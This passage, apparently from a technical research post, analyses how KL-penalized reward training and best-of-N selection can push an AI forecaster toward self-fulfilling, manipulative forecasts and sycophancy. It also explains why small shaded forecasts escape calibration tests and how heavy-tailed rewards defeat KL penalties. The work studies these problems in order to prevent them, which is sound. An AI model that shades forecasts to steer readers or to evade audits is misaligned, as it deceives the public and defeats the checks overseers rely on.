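Occasional high rewards for honest answers can reverse this effect. Shapira and colleagues give an example where every sycophantic answer earns a reward of 1, while corrections usually earn 0 and occasionally earn some larger reward R. If the average correction earns less than 1, a weak tilt makes sycophancy more common, but a strong enough tilt makes it less common because it gives so much weight to the corrections that earn R. This reversal is much less dependable for forecasts. When the chance of a run is 60% and no available information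 would improve that estimate, no honest forecast has an expected Brier reward above −0.24, but a manipulative forecast can exceed that limit by changing how likely the run is.

### The approximation for a weak tilt

When β is much larger than the differences in score, exp(s/β) is close to 1 + s/β. Substituting this into the covariance formula gives the approximation behind Theorem 2 of Shapira and colleagues. For two classes, the covariance between class membership and score is ε(1 − ε) times the difference in average scores, so

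excess tendency ≈ ε(1 − ε)·Δ/β

Here Δ is the gap between the class averages, and the highest scores have no special importance. In the original two-score example at β = 1, the approximation gives an excess of 0.015 percentage points, and the exact value is 0.016. At β = 0.1, it gives 0.15 points, and the exact value is 0.35. At β = 0.02, it gives 0.75 points, but the exact value is 64. The approximation is useful only when Δ/β is well below one.

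The exact formula also contains the factor ε(1 − ε), which is close to zero when the base model is confident in its own knowledge. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, which holds when the tilt is weak. In the bank's case, the factor is 0.001, but the excess tendency at β = 0.02 is still 64 points because m₁ is 1,808 times as large as m₀. A low base rate delays the rise in manipulation, and how much protection that gives depends on where the base rate comes from.

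The paper's Lemma 1 explains why the probability of manipulation rises so fast once it starts to rise. At any β, the probability of a behaviour changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance between the behaviour and the score under the tilted model. For two classes with fixed scores, this rate is P(1 − P)·Δ, where P is the current probability of manipulation and Δ is the manipulative class's score advantage. When P is 0.1%, a small increase in 1/β has about 1/250 of the effect it has when P is 50%.

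### Evidence from sycophancy experiments

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a score gap measured in advance predicts which way behaviour shifts. They used trivia, misconception and mathematics questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds a user's mistaken view to ordinary questions. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user says the model's answer seems wrong and asks whether the model is sure.

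For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user in 64 of them and to give the correct answer in the other 64. They scored all the responses with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, which other developers had trained on human preferences. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses supporting the user scored higher on average than the corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

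The researchers then separated the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N selection to a different model, a fine-tuned Llama 3. Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, than before.

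The experiment supports the predicted direction fairly convincingly, because the researchers measured the gaps on one set of responses and the behaviour in a different model. It does not test the exponential, because they did not train models at several KL coefficients and compare the results with exp(Δ/β), and best-of-N follows a different formula. The researchers acknowledge that the gaps may also partly reflect style, since responses written to support a user may sound warmer or more assured, and the study did not control for length or tone.

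The same algebra applies to forecasting, since it holds for any division of answers into classes and any score. But the 30–40% figure describes the preferences of particular reward models, so forecasting needs its own. The equivalent figure would be the share of questions on which readers respond strongly enough for an influential forecast to outscore an honest one, and experiments on sycophancy cannot measure it.

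The gap also has a different source. Shapira and colleagues suggest that when a reward directly checks correctness, as a unit test does, a gap in favour of bad behaviour is best seen as a failure to specify the check properly. The Brier reward in the bank's case has no such flaw, since the self-fulfilling 90% forecast is accurate. The problem is that accuracy does not capture what the newspaper's readers want from a forecast.

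The gap is also harder to measure for forecasts. A reward model can score 128 responses to the same prompt in seconds. To find the expected score of each of 128 bank forecasts, a developer would need to know what depositors would do after reading it, but the newspaper can publish only one, and the developer would then see only whether a run happened, not how likely it was. The developer would have to simulate the readers or compare many similar banks.

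### Expected scores and lucky ones

The formulas above use s(y), the score averaged over possible outcomes, although training observes only one realized outcome at a time. They use the average because J is an expected score and the model produces its forecast before it is known which banks will fail. Over many questions that the model cannot distinguish, the effects of lucky and unlucky outcomes average out before the exponential is applied.

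To separate luck from influence, suppose the forecasts stay secret and the chance of a run is 60%. A 90% forecast then earns 0.15 more Brier reward than a 60% forecast if a run occurs, and 0.45 less if it doesn't. It scores higher more often than not, but its average score is 0.09 lower. At β = 0.05, a tilt on expected scores therefore multiplies the odds of the exaggerated forecast by exp(−1.8), or about 0.17.

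By contrast, a tilt on the realized score of a single bank multiplies the odds of "90%" by 20 if a run occurs and nearly eliminates that answer if not. If the base rate of "90%" is 0.001, its average probability across the two cases is 1.2%, about 12 times the base rate, even though the forecast has no influence on the outcome and a worse expected score. For small base rates, the tilt makes this exaggerated forecast more common on average when β is below about 0.41. Above that, the heavier penalty for a miss makes it rarer on average.

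This can matter in ordinary training. If a model sees a question often enough to remember its outcome, that question has only one possible outcome during training, and the optimum for it is the tilt on the realized score. Turtel and colleagues compared eight attempts at each question, and all eight were scored on the same outcome. An exaggerated attempt would have scored higher than an honest one on most questions like the secret bank forecast. Such comparisons can still favour the honest forecast over many questions, because the exaggerated forecast occasionally misses, and then loses three times as much as it gains from each win.

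Best-of-N discards that information because it uses only the order of the scores. If a developer draws several forecasts, waits for the outcome and keeps the highest-scoring one as a training example, "90%" beats "60%" in 60% of cases, regardless of how large its losses are in the rest. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) shows that, when no answers tie, best-of-N multiplies each answer's base probability by an amount proportional to F^(N−1), where F is the share of base-model answers that score no higher. This is an exponential tilt on the logarithm of F rather than on the raw score, with N − 1 in the role of 1/β.

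Best-of-N and the exponential tilt differ even if the selector knows every expected score. If manipulative forecasts always score highest, best-of-N returns one whenever its sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With a base rate of ε = 0.001, that probability is 1% for N = 10, 9.5% for N = 100 and 50% for N = 693. It is the same whether manipulation gains 0.15 or 0.0015, while the exponential tilt at β = 0.02 gives 64% for the larger gain and 0.11% for the smaller. Best-of-N is more sensitive to trivial gains, but it can never multiply an answer's probability by more than N, whereas the tilt's factor grows exponentially as β falls.

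Some results obtained with best-of-N also hold for the tilt. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured how the benefit of optimization grew with the number of comparisons used to train a reward model. The curve had the same shape when an exponential tilt over sampled responses replaced best-of-N. But this result is about average reward, and sampling gives little information about rare behaviour. If a model's base rate of manipulative answers is 0.001, a pool of 100 responses contains none about 90% of the time, and reweighting the pool cannot then produce one.

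A softer version of best-of-N removes the dependence on ranks by drawing n answers and picking one at random, with weights proportional to exp(score/β). According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), for scores between 0 and 1 the expected reward approaches that of the exact tilt as n grows, with a relative shortfall of at most M/(M + n), where M depends on the base model and β. For the bank at β = 0.02, with one added to the Brier reward to bring it into that range, M is about 58,000. The bound is therefore weak until n reaches the tens of thousands, although the actual shortfall may be much smaller.

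Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that softening also reduces the harm from over-optimizing a score, especially a poor one. A single realized outcome is a poor measure of a forecast's expected score, so their result favours soft selection over always picking the highest-scoring forecast. At β = 0.05, though, lucky forecasts still gain a large advantage in the single-bank calculation. Averaging each kind of forecast's score over many comparable events addresses this more directly.

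When forecasts are selected after the outcome, a manipulative forecast can win by luck as well as by influence. Suppose the newspaper publishes "60%", keeps several "90%" forecasts unpublished, and later scores all of them against what happened. Depositors never saw the unpublished forecasts, so those forecasts had no influence, but they still win 60% of the time by luck. If the newspaper instead publishes "90%" for one bank and "60%" for an identical one, the "90%" forecast causes a run in 90% of cases and wins 90% of the comparisons. Only the additional 30 percentage points come from influence. A developer who estimated the incentive to manipulate from win rates alone would have to subtract the part due to luck.

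## What happens when manipulation is a slight shading of an honest number?

The alarming 90% forecast was far from the honest 60%, and the base model rarely produced it. A forecaster can also influence an event by publishing a number only a few points from the honest one. Suppose the newspaper's model forecasts whether a concert will sell out. The honest forecast is 70%, and a higher number makes some readers buy tickets early. The model might publish 74%. No editor would find that number odd, and the base model produces it fairly often.

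Let p* be the honest forecast, meaning the fixed point, and let the event's probability follow the published number p along a straight line:

f(p) = p* + a·(p − p*)

This is Chan's drift model, with the slope a in place of α. If a = 0.2, publishing 80% instead of 70% raises the chance of a sell-out to 72%.

### The score of a shifted forecast

Write x for the shift, p − p*. The event's probability is then p* + ax, and the forecast misses it by (1 − a)x. Putting both into the expected Brier reward gives

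R(x) = −(1 − a)²x² − (p* + ax)·(1 − p* − ax)

and multiplying out leaves

R(x) = −p*(1 − p*) + a(2p* − 1)·x − (1 − 2a)·x²

The term in x is the gain from making the event more predictable, and the term in x² is mostly the loss from being wrong. When x is near zero, x² is much smaller than x, so a small enough shift in the right direction gives a net gain unless the forecast has no influence or p* is exactly 50%.

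For the concert, the change in score is 0.08x − 0.6x², which is largest at x = 0.067. The model publishes 76.7%, the chance of a sell-out rises to 71.3%, and the gain is about 0.0027, less than 2% of the gain from the bank run. Most of the shift in the forecast is inaccuracy, because the chance of a sell-out rises by only a fifth as much.

Two published results confirm the 0.067. For the quadratic score, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best report p is at most a/(1 − a) times |p − ½| away from the fixed point. For the concert, that bound is 0.25 × 0.267, or 0.067, which exactly equals the gap. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyze a biased coin whose chance of heads shifts with the forecast. If a 50% forecast would leave the chance at ½ + μ, the fixed point is μ/(1 − a) above one half and the best forecast is μ/(1 − 2a) above it. A 50% forecast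 for the concert would leave its chance at 66%, so μ is 0.16, which puts the fixed point at 70% and the best forecast at 76.7%. The expected loss given for the same coin in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) also yields the gain of 0.0027.

When a is positive, the best forecast is always further from 50% than the honest one. For a concert with an honest forecast of 30%, the best forecast would be 23.3%. The best forecast moves toward 50% if a is negative, which could happen when readers who see a high number assume they are too late for tickets. With a = −0.2, the model would publish 67.1%, and the chance of a sell-out would rise to 70.6%. In both cases, the event becomes more predictable.

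### Adding the KL penalty

A base model asked the same question many times will give a range of numbers. Suppose these follow a normal distribution centred on p* with variance s², and ignore the limits at 0 and 1. The tilt multiplies this distribution by exp(R(x)/β), so apart from constants the new exponent is

−x²/(2s²) + [ a(2p* − 1)·x − (1 − 2a)·x² ] / β

This is still quadratic in x, so the tilted forecasts also follow a normal distribution. Completing the square gives its mean:

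mean shift = a(2p* − 1) / ( β/s² + 2(1 − 2a) )

for a below ½. We derived this formula directly from the tilt, and it describes the exact optimum rather than measurements of a trained model. The table applies it to the concert, with a spread s of 10 percentage points.

| KL coefficient β | Mean shift (points) | Chance of a sell-out at that forecast | Share of the possible gain | Remaining spread (points) |
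|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 70.0% | 2% | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 70.1% | 20% | 9.4 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 70.7% | 79% | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 6.2 | 71.2% | 99% | 2.8 |
| no penalty | 6.7 | 71.3% | 100% | 0 |

The last column shows an honest improvement. Random scatter around 70% lowers the base model's expected score by 0.006, more than twice what shading can add, and the tilt removes this scatter as it moves the mean. Most of the rise in score that a developer would see therefore comes from more consistent forecasts, and a small part comes from manipulation.

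Chan's formula for audited forecasters has the same form. If an audit penalizes a shift of x by k·x² on average, the best shift is a(2p* − 1)/(2k + 2(1 − 2a)), so the KL penalty gives the same mean shift as an audit with k = β/(2s²). For the concert, a coefficient of 0.02 is equivalent to an audit whose average penalty is the squared distance from the honest forecast. The KL penalty doesn't require an auditor who knows the honest number, as long as the base model's forecasts centre on that number. If they already centre near 75%, the penalty keeps the trained model near 75%.

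### No threshold

For the bank, with a base rate of one in a thousand, the probability of manipulation went from 10% to 90% as β fell by a factor of two. The concert forecast has no such jump. Its shift reaches half the maximum at

β = 2(1 − 2a)·s²

which is 0.012 here. It is at 10% of the maximum when β is 0.108 and at 90% when β is 0.0013, a range of a factor of 81. Every increase in β reduces the shading a little, and no finite β removes it.

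The difference comes from how common the manipulative answers are in the base model. Shifting a normal distribution by x, with its standard deviation s fixed, produces a KL divergence of x²/(2s²). The full shift of 6.7 points produces a divergence of only 0.22, whereas always giving an answer that the base model gives one time in a thousand produces 6.9. If the shaded forecast were a separate answer with that base rate and the same gain of 0.0027, a coefficient of 0.01 would raise its probability only from 0.10% to 0.13%. With the same gain and coefficient, the smooth tilt moves the average forecast by more than half of the maximum.

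The base rate ε is no longer informative for shaded forecasts. Any concert forecast between 70% and 83.3% scores better than 70% because of its influence, so about 41% of the base model's forecasts already count as manipulative, although they are only noise. At β = 0.01, this share rises to 63%. The variance s² of the base model's forecasts now plays the role of ε. For a weak tilt, the excess tendency toward a distinct answer is about ε(1 − ε)·Δ/β, and the mean shift of a shaded forecast is about s²·a(2p* − 1)/β. Both formulas multiply a variance under the base model by a score difference and divide by β. If the base model always gave the same number, s² would be zero and the tilt could not shift the forecast.

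*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an indication of how large s is in practice. It reports five runs of a forecasting agent on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The agent calculates a starting probability from a quantitative model, then adjusts it for recent news. The standard deviation of its forecasts on each question averaged 4.1 points with the language model GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points with a smaller version, and was below 10 points on 94–96% of the questions. With a spread of 4.1 points, the concert forecast would shift by 1.1 points at β = 0.01, compared with 3.6 in the table. This agent follows a fixed procedure, so a model that reasons freely before naming a number may well vary more. Without a KL penalty, the forecast shifts by the full 6.7 points regardless of the spread.

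### When the event follows the forecast closely

The x² term in the score changes sign when a exceeds ½. Each further step from the honest number then adds more to the score than the last, because the event follows the forecast closely enough that the extra predictability outweighs the extra error. The best report is therefore always 0% or 100%. With a = 0.6, publishing 100% for the concert raises the chance of a sell-out to 88% and the score by 0.09, about 34 times the gain from the best shading at a = 0.2.

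The KL penalty can still keep the forecasts around a single peak if β is above 2(2a − 1)·s², which corresponds to Chan's condition on the cost of an audit. With a = 0.6 and a spread of 10 points, this minimum is 0.004. As β falls, the limit at 100% becomes important well before β reaches that minimum. At β = 0.1 the mean shifts by 2.5 points, but at β = 0.01 the formula would put the mean at 110%. Cutting the distribution off at 100% gives a mean forecast of about 93%. The mean still changes continuously with β, but a developer who lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01 would see a barely noticeable bias turn into near certainty.

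The bank is also an example of this case. Around the 60% forecast, its response curve has a slope of about 1.2, so depositors amplify a small shift in the forecast. Publishing 65% raises the chance of a run to 66% and scores about 0.016 higher than publishing 60%. A model whose forecasts scatter around 60% could therefore move to alarming forecasts in small steps, each scoring better than the last, even if the base model almost never gave 90%.

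### Detecting a small shift

A single forecast of 74% for the concert is almost no evidence of a shift, since the base model often gives that number by chance. At β = 0.01, comparing about 90 forecasts from the base model with 90 from the trained model would detect the 3.6-point difference four times in five, using the usual 5% significance test. But the difference might not be manipulation, because the trained model may have learned something true about concerts.

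Averaging forecasts does not remove the shift. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging several forecasts of the same question improves the Brier score, and its system averages ten. For the concert at β = 0.01, averaging ten forecasts would reduce the random spread from 6.7 points to 2.1 but leave the 3.6-point shift unchanged.

A calibration test compares forecasts with outcomes, checking whether events given a 74% chance happen 74% of the time. The trained model publishes 73.6% on average and the concerts sell out 70.7% of the time, so the test has to detect a gap of 2.9 points. Having the same four-in-five chance of detecting it would take about 1,900 similar concerts. At β = 0.1 the gap is under 0.6 points, and the number of concerts rises to about 50,000. Pooling different kinds of events can hide the gap altogether. If half the concerts have an honest forecast of 70% and half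 30%, the model overstates the first group by as much as it understates the second, so its overall average is exactly right.

The gap also shrinks as the event follows the forecast more closely, since only (1 − a) of the shift remains as error. If a were 0.9, a 3.6-point shift would leave a gap of less than 0.4 points, and detecting it would take more than 100,000 concerts. At a fixed point there is no gap. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that learning algorithms can find forecasts that shape events and still pass a large collection of calibration tests. An observer who saw only the forecasts and outcomes might conclude that such a forecaster was very good and had no influence on events.

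Checking how well a model ranks events is no safer. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy but lose access to it because their predicted survival is worse. They then die sooner, so the model separates long from short survival better than before.

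The same paper proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcome probabilities. This suggests comparing calibration on secret and published forecasts. For the concert at β = 0.01, the calibration gap would be 3.6 points for secret forecasts and 2.9 for published ones, and the 0.7-point difference is the influence of publication. Measuring such a small difference would take roughly 60,000 concerts in each group, so the comparison is practical only for much stronger effects.

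Experiments that vary the forecast on purpose are more efficient. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, explain that a prediction's effect is usually hard to separate from the effect of the facts behind it, and that randomizing predictions is one way to do so. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn this idea into a test that gives groups different predictions and compares their outcomes. If the newspaper randomly raised or lowered its concert forecasts by 10 points, sell-out rates in the two groups would differ by 4 points, and about 2,050 concerts per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Gower-Winter and Krempl also find settings with too few interventions available to detect any influence, and they note that collecting more can be expensive or unethical. It would be unethical,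 for example, for a newspaper to deliberately publish wrong forecasts about banks.

Such an experiment measures a, and so the size of the incentive, but not whether the model acts on it. To test that, a developer could compare how far training moved the forecasts on questions where a is large and on similar questions where it is close to zero. This requires no outcomes, only many samples from the model before and after training. The comparison also helps rule out another cause of extreme forecasts. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that some versions of the training algorithm GRPO produce overconfident forecasts even when the forecasts have no influence on events. This overconfidence should appear on both sets of questions, while shading should be larger where readers respond to the forecast.

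## When does a larger KL coefficient shrink the tendency, and what remains?

Raising β from 0.02 to 0.2 leaves the bank's Δ at 0.15 and changes only how far training moves the model toward the better-scoring forecast.

When Δ is positive and ε lies strictly between 0 and 1, the factor exp(Δ/β) exceeds 1 at every finite β, so the trained model manipulates more often than the base model. Under the weak-tilt approximation, doubling a large β roughly halves the excess but never removes it. With a base rate of one in a thousand, the base model would publish 1,000 manipulative forecasts in a million. The trained model would publish about 1,162 at β = 1, 1,015 at β = 10 and 1,001 or 1,002 at β = 100. Raising β further cannot bring the count below 1,000, because it only moves the trained model closer to the base model. If ε is exactly zero, the trained model's rate is also zero at every positive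 β.

When Δ is negative, a larger KL coefficient preserves more of the tendency. Suppose the depositors in another town ignore the newspaper. A 90% forecast then has no influence and scores 0.09 less than the honest 60%. If the base model has an alarmist bias and publishes "90%" in 5% of such cases, the tilt lowers this to 0.06% at β = 0.02, but only to 3.2% at β = 0.2.

A developer can also make Δ negative on purpose. If an audit of the kind Chan studied took 0.2 off the expected score of the bank's alarming forecast, Δ would fall from 0.15 to −0.05. At β = 0.02, the rate of manipulation would drop from one in a thousand to about one in 12,000, and a smaller β would lower it further.

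### Skill and influence get the same multiplier

The exponent of the tilt contains only the total score. If an answer gains 0.05 from better information and 0.05 from its influence on readers, the tilt multiplies its odds by exp(0.1/β), the same factor as if the whole gain came from either source. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes a similar point about training on human judgments, which he also describes as an exponential tilt. Such training improves quality when the learned reward matches true quality, and can amplify the reward's errors when it does not.

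Turtel and colleagues reported an average skill gain of 0.021, which at β = 0.02 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 3. At the same β, the bank's manipulation gain of 0.15 multiplies the odds by about 1,800. But the 0.021 is an average over a whole test set, including questions on which training may have changed little, while the 0.15 comes from one bank with very nervous depositors. If one question in a hundred offered a gain of 0.15, a model that always took it would raise its average score by only 0.0015.

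On a single question, skill can gain as much as influence. In Arun's example of the AI laboratories, the self-fulfilling forecast of 10% gained 0.16. Suppose instead that the chance of caution was 10% all along. Careful research that moved a model's forecast from 50% to 10% would also gain 0.16. If the two answers have the same base probability, the tilt makes them equally common at every β.

The next table shows the trade-off. The middle column is for a question that readers cannot affect. For this question, we assume that the base model gives the better answer 20% of the time and that this answer gains 0.021. The last column is for the bank, with a base rate of 0.1%.

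| KL coefficient β | Probability of the more skilful answer | Probability of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 0.45% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 2.0% |
| 0.02 | 42% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 99.97% |
| 0.005 | 94% | over 99.99% |

A developer who wants to keep manipulation at 2% for banks like this one must set β to 0.05, which leaves most of the available skill unused. Because 0.15 is about seven times 0.021, the log odds of manipulation shift about seven times as far as those of the skilful answer at any β. The developer could set a separate β for each kind of question, but would first need to know which questions readers can affect.

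### Scores without a ceiling

A Brier reward lies between −1 and 0, so one answer can outscore another by at most 1 on a single question, and the tilt can multiply the odds of one answer over another by at most exp(1/β). When the honest alternative is accurate, the score gap Δ cannot exceed 0.25, and the limit falls to exp(0.25/β). This is about 12 at β = 0.1 and 270,000 at β = 0.02. A limit of 270,000 offers little practical protection, but a bounded score does guarantee that the tilted optimum exists.

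Without such a bound, a KL penalty can fail at every coefficient. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a reward that equals true usefulness plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The paper proves that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some other model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. When the error causes the heavy tail, that model may be no more useful than the base model.

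Their construction moves a small amount of probability to extremely high rewards. Suppose the base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and we raise that probability to 10/t. When t = 1,000, 1% of the new model's answers have rewards above t, the average reward rises by about 15, and the divergence is 0.15. When t = 100,000, only 0.01% of answers have rewards above t and the average again rises by about 15, but the divergence is 0.0024. For any β, a large enough t makes the penalty negligible.

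An exponential tail is the borderline case. If the base model exceeds t with probability exp(−t), the same change raises the average reward by about 10 but produces a divergence of nearly 10. The KL penalty therefore outweighs the added reward when β is above 1, but not when β is below 1.

Extreme answers remain rare even in the heavy-tailed case, because by Pinsker's inequality a divergence of 0.0024 can change the probability of any class of answers by at most about 3.5 percentage points. The penalty still limits how often the model gives extreme answers, but no longer limits how much reward it gets from them.

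Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, which is light-tailed, but Starling's results on random sequences were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring inputs found only extremely improbable ones. A model that used the best of them in 1% of its answers would gain about 0.02 in reward at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it does not rule out a heavy tail.

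*Catastrophic Goodhart* also proves that if usefulness and error are independent and light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, the optimum becomes arbitrarily useful as β approaches zero. This guarantee doesn't cover forecasters scored by the Brier rule, because accuracy has an upper limit, and skill and influence need not be independent.

The logarithmic score can never exceed zero, so the construction above does not apply to it directly, but it has no lower limit, which creates a different problem. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and the base model answers "0%" in 999 cases out of 1,000. The expected score of "0%" is minus infinity, so at any finite β the tilt gives that answer no probability, and all the probability goes to whatever the base model answers in the remaining case. The answer "0.01%" has an expected score of about −0.09, so this extreme result requires forecasts of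 exactly 0% or 100%.

Developers can avoid it by treating every forecast below 1% as 1% and every forecast above 99% as 99%. They should be careful about clipping the reward itself, because Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce errors. If the logarithmic score could not fall below −4.6, the score for a 1% forecast when the event happens, the best forecast for any event with a chance below about 2.7% would be 0%.

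The incentive to manipulate is much larger if the developer subtracts a market's logarithmic score from the model's. This doesn't change which report is best for a forecaster without influence, but it can for one with influence. Suppose the newspaper asks whether somebody will leave a pineapple on the steps of the town hall tomorrow. The market gives this one chance in a million, but a published forecast of 90% would inspire enough readers to make it 90% likely. Under the ordinary logarithmic score, the 90% forecast would score −0.33 on average, and the honest forecast of one in a million would score almost exactly zero. Relative to the market, the 90% forecast scores 12.1 on average and the honest one scores zero. Even at β = 1, the tilt would multiply the odds of the 90% forecast against the honest one by about 180,000.

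Relative scores have no upper limit, because the market can give an event any probability above zero. Whether their tail is heavy depends on the base model. If the model's chance of causing an event falls in proportion to the market's probability, the tail is roughly exponential. The tail could be heavier if one willing reader can cause events about equally easily whether the market's probability is a million or a billion times lower. Although each Brier reward is bounded, the sum over linked questions could also have a heavy tail if the number of questions is sometimes very large.

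Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose limiting a Rényi divergence instead of KL. KL averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, while the order-2 Rényi divergence takes the logarithm of the average, so it gives more weight to large increases for rare answers. They prove that a fixed Rényi limit keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, stronger versions of this limit also kept the learned reward closer to a more trusted one than KL did. They added the heavy tails artificially in some of these experiments, because common public reward models look light-tailed.

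For the bank, a KL limit of 0.041 would allow manipulation to rise from 0.1% to 2.0%, while an order-2 Rényi limit of the same size would allow a rise to only 0.75%. On the skill question above, the better answer could rise from 20% to 32% under the KL limit and to 28% under the Rényi limit. In this comparison, the Rényi limit restricts manipulation more than the better answer only because manipulation starts out rarer. It would restrict an equally rare insight just as much.

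Other guarantees for KL-penalized training also depend on light tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves bounds that hold when the learner's model of the reward is somewhat wrong, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### When manipulation makes manipulation easier

So far we have held Δ fixed, but it could grow with the forecaster's record. Depositors who have seen several alarming forecasts come true may react more strongly to the next one. The following model of this feedback is our own simplification, and nobody has fitted it to a real forecaster.

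Let q now stand for the share of the newspaper's forecasts that are manipulative. Suppose the gain from publishing a manipulative forecast is a·q, where a is the gain when every forecast is manipulative. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier examples.) Depositors adjust to the latest version of the model, and the developer then trains a new version, always starting from the same base model and penalizing divergence from it. The process settles when

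logit q = logit ε + a·q/β

where logit q is the log odds, ln(q/(1 − q)).

With a/β = 6 and ε = 0.05, the equation has solutions near 7.7%, 47% and 93.5%. The middle one is unstable, since any small departure from it grows with each round of training. After ten rounds, a model that starts by manipulating in 45% of cases falls to 9.6%, while one that starts at 50% rises to 92.6%. So two newspapers with the same base model, readers and coefficient could end up with very different forecasters because of what each published early on.

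Near a solution, each round multiplies a small deviation by (a/β)·q(1 − q). Since q(1 − q) is at most one quarter, deviations always shrink if a/β is below 4, which leaves only one solution. Two stable solutions require a/β above 4 and a base rate within a range that depends on a/β. For a/β = 6, the range is 3.2% to 7.0%. With a base rate of 0.1%, a/β must exceed about 10 for two stable solutions to exist.

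Having only one solution does not make the forecasts honest. If ε is 0.3 and a/β is 4, the only solution is 95%.

This feedback can make a mistake in setting β hard to undo. Let a be 0.15 and ε be 0.05, and suppose the developer gradually lowers β from 0.03. The rate of manipulation rises slowly from 7% to 14.5%, then jumps above 99% when β falls below about 0.0186. Raising β back to 0.02 leaves the rate near 99%, because depositors now expect alarming forecasts to come true. The rate falls to 75% as β rises further, and drops to 7% only when β exceeds about 0.028.

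All of these results hold only if the developer keeps the original base model as the reference. If each new model becomes the reference for the next round, the tilts accumulate. With a constant gain, k rounds at coefficient β have the same effect as one round at β/k. With feedback, when a/β = 1 and ε = 0.05, manipulation stays at 5.3% under a fixed reference but passes 50% in the 23rd round under a moving one. No finite coefficient prevents this rise, although a larger one delays it.

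*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a related feedback loop and shows how controlling it can affect accuracy. In its example, a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which makes people watch them longer. Suppose a video's quality accounts for 10 minutes of viewing, and each predicted minute adds b minutes. If b is 1.5, repeatedly retraining on the latest data makes the predictions grow without limit.

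Hardt adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. Each new prediction is then (10 + b × the old prediction)/(1 + δ), which converges from any starting point if 1 + δ is larger than b. With δ = 1, the prediction settles at 20 minutes. But a prediction of 20 makes people watch for 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 minutes, so the penalty stabilizes the loop by holding the prediction at half the true figure. Hardt's response is linear, so it has at most one fixed point when b differs from 1 + δ. The bank's feedback model can have two stable fixed points because manipulation pulls the model more strongly as it spreads, up to a maximum of 100%.

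### Stable and optimal policies

Performative reinforcement learning covers such loops more generally. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a forecaster is a policy whose actions are forecasts. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced a framework in which using a policy changes the environment's rewards and how it moves between states. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best choice in the environment it creates. A performatively optimal policy, like a performatively optimal forecast, does best once its own effect is counted.

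The paper's example has two actions. If a policy takes the first with probability θ, the first action gives a reward of ½ − cθ and the second gives ½ + cθ, where c is a small positive number. Always taking the second action is stable, because at θ = 0 both actions give a reward of ½ and there is no reason to switch. The optimal policy takes the first action a quarter of the time, for an average reward of ½ + c/8. This policy is unstable because, once the rewards have adjusted to it, the second action gives more, and a learner that treats those rewards as fixed would switch entirely to the second action.

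The solutions of the bank's feedback equation are stable policies. In each round, the developer trains against depositors whose trust reflects the previous model, so the score includes a forecast's effect on its own bank, but not its effect on how much depositors will trust later forecasts. If honest forecasts always earn the same, a performatively optimal model would maximize a·q² − β·KL, which gives

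logit q = logit ε + 2a·q/β

at any maximum. With a/β = 6 and ε = 0.05, the only solution is about 99.99%, far above the lower stable rate of 7.7%. This model would build up the depositors' trust because trust makes manipulation more profitable.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, treat stable policies as second best and design an algorithm that finds the optimal policy. This makes sense when the reward measures what people want. But when a public forecaster is rewarded for accuracy, the optimal policy can be much worse for readers than a stable one, so a developer may prefer retraining that ignores long-term influence.

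Enough regularization makes retraining converge in this framework too. Mandal and colleagues add a quadratic penalty on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, and prove that retraining converges to a single stable policy of the penalized problem if the penalty exceeds a threshold proportional to how sensitively the environment responds. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar condition for ordinary prediction, where retraining converges if the loss curves strongly enough relative to the effect of predictions on the data.

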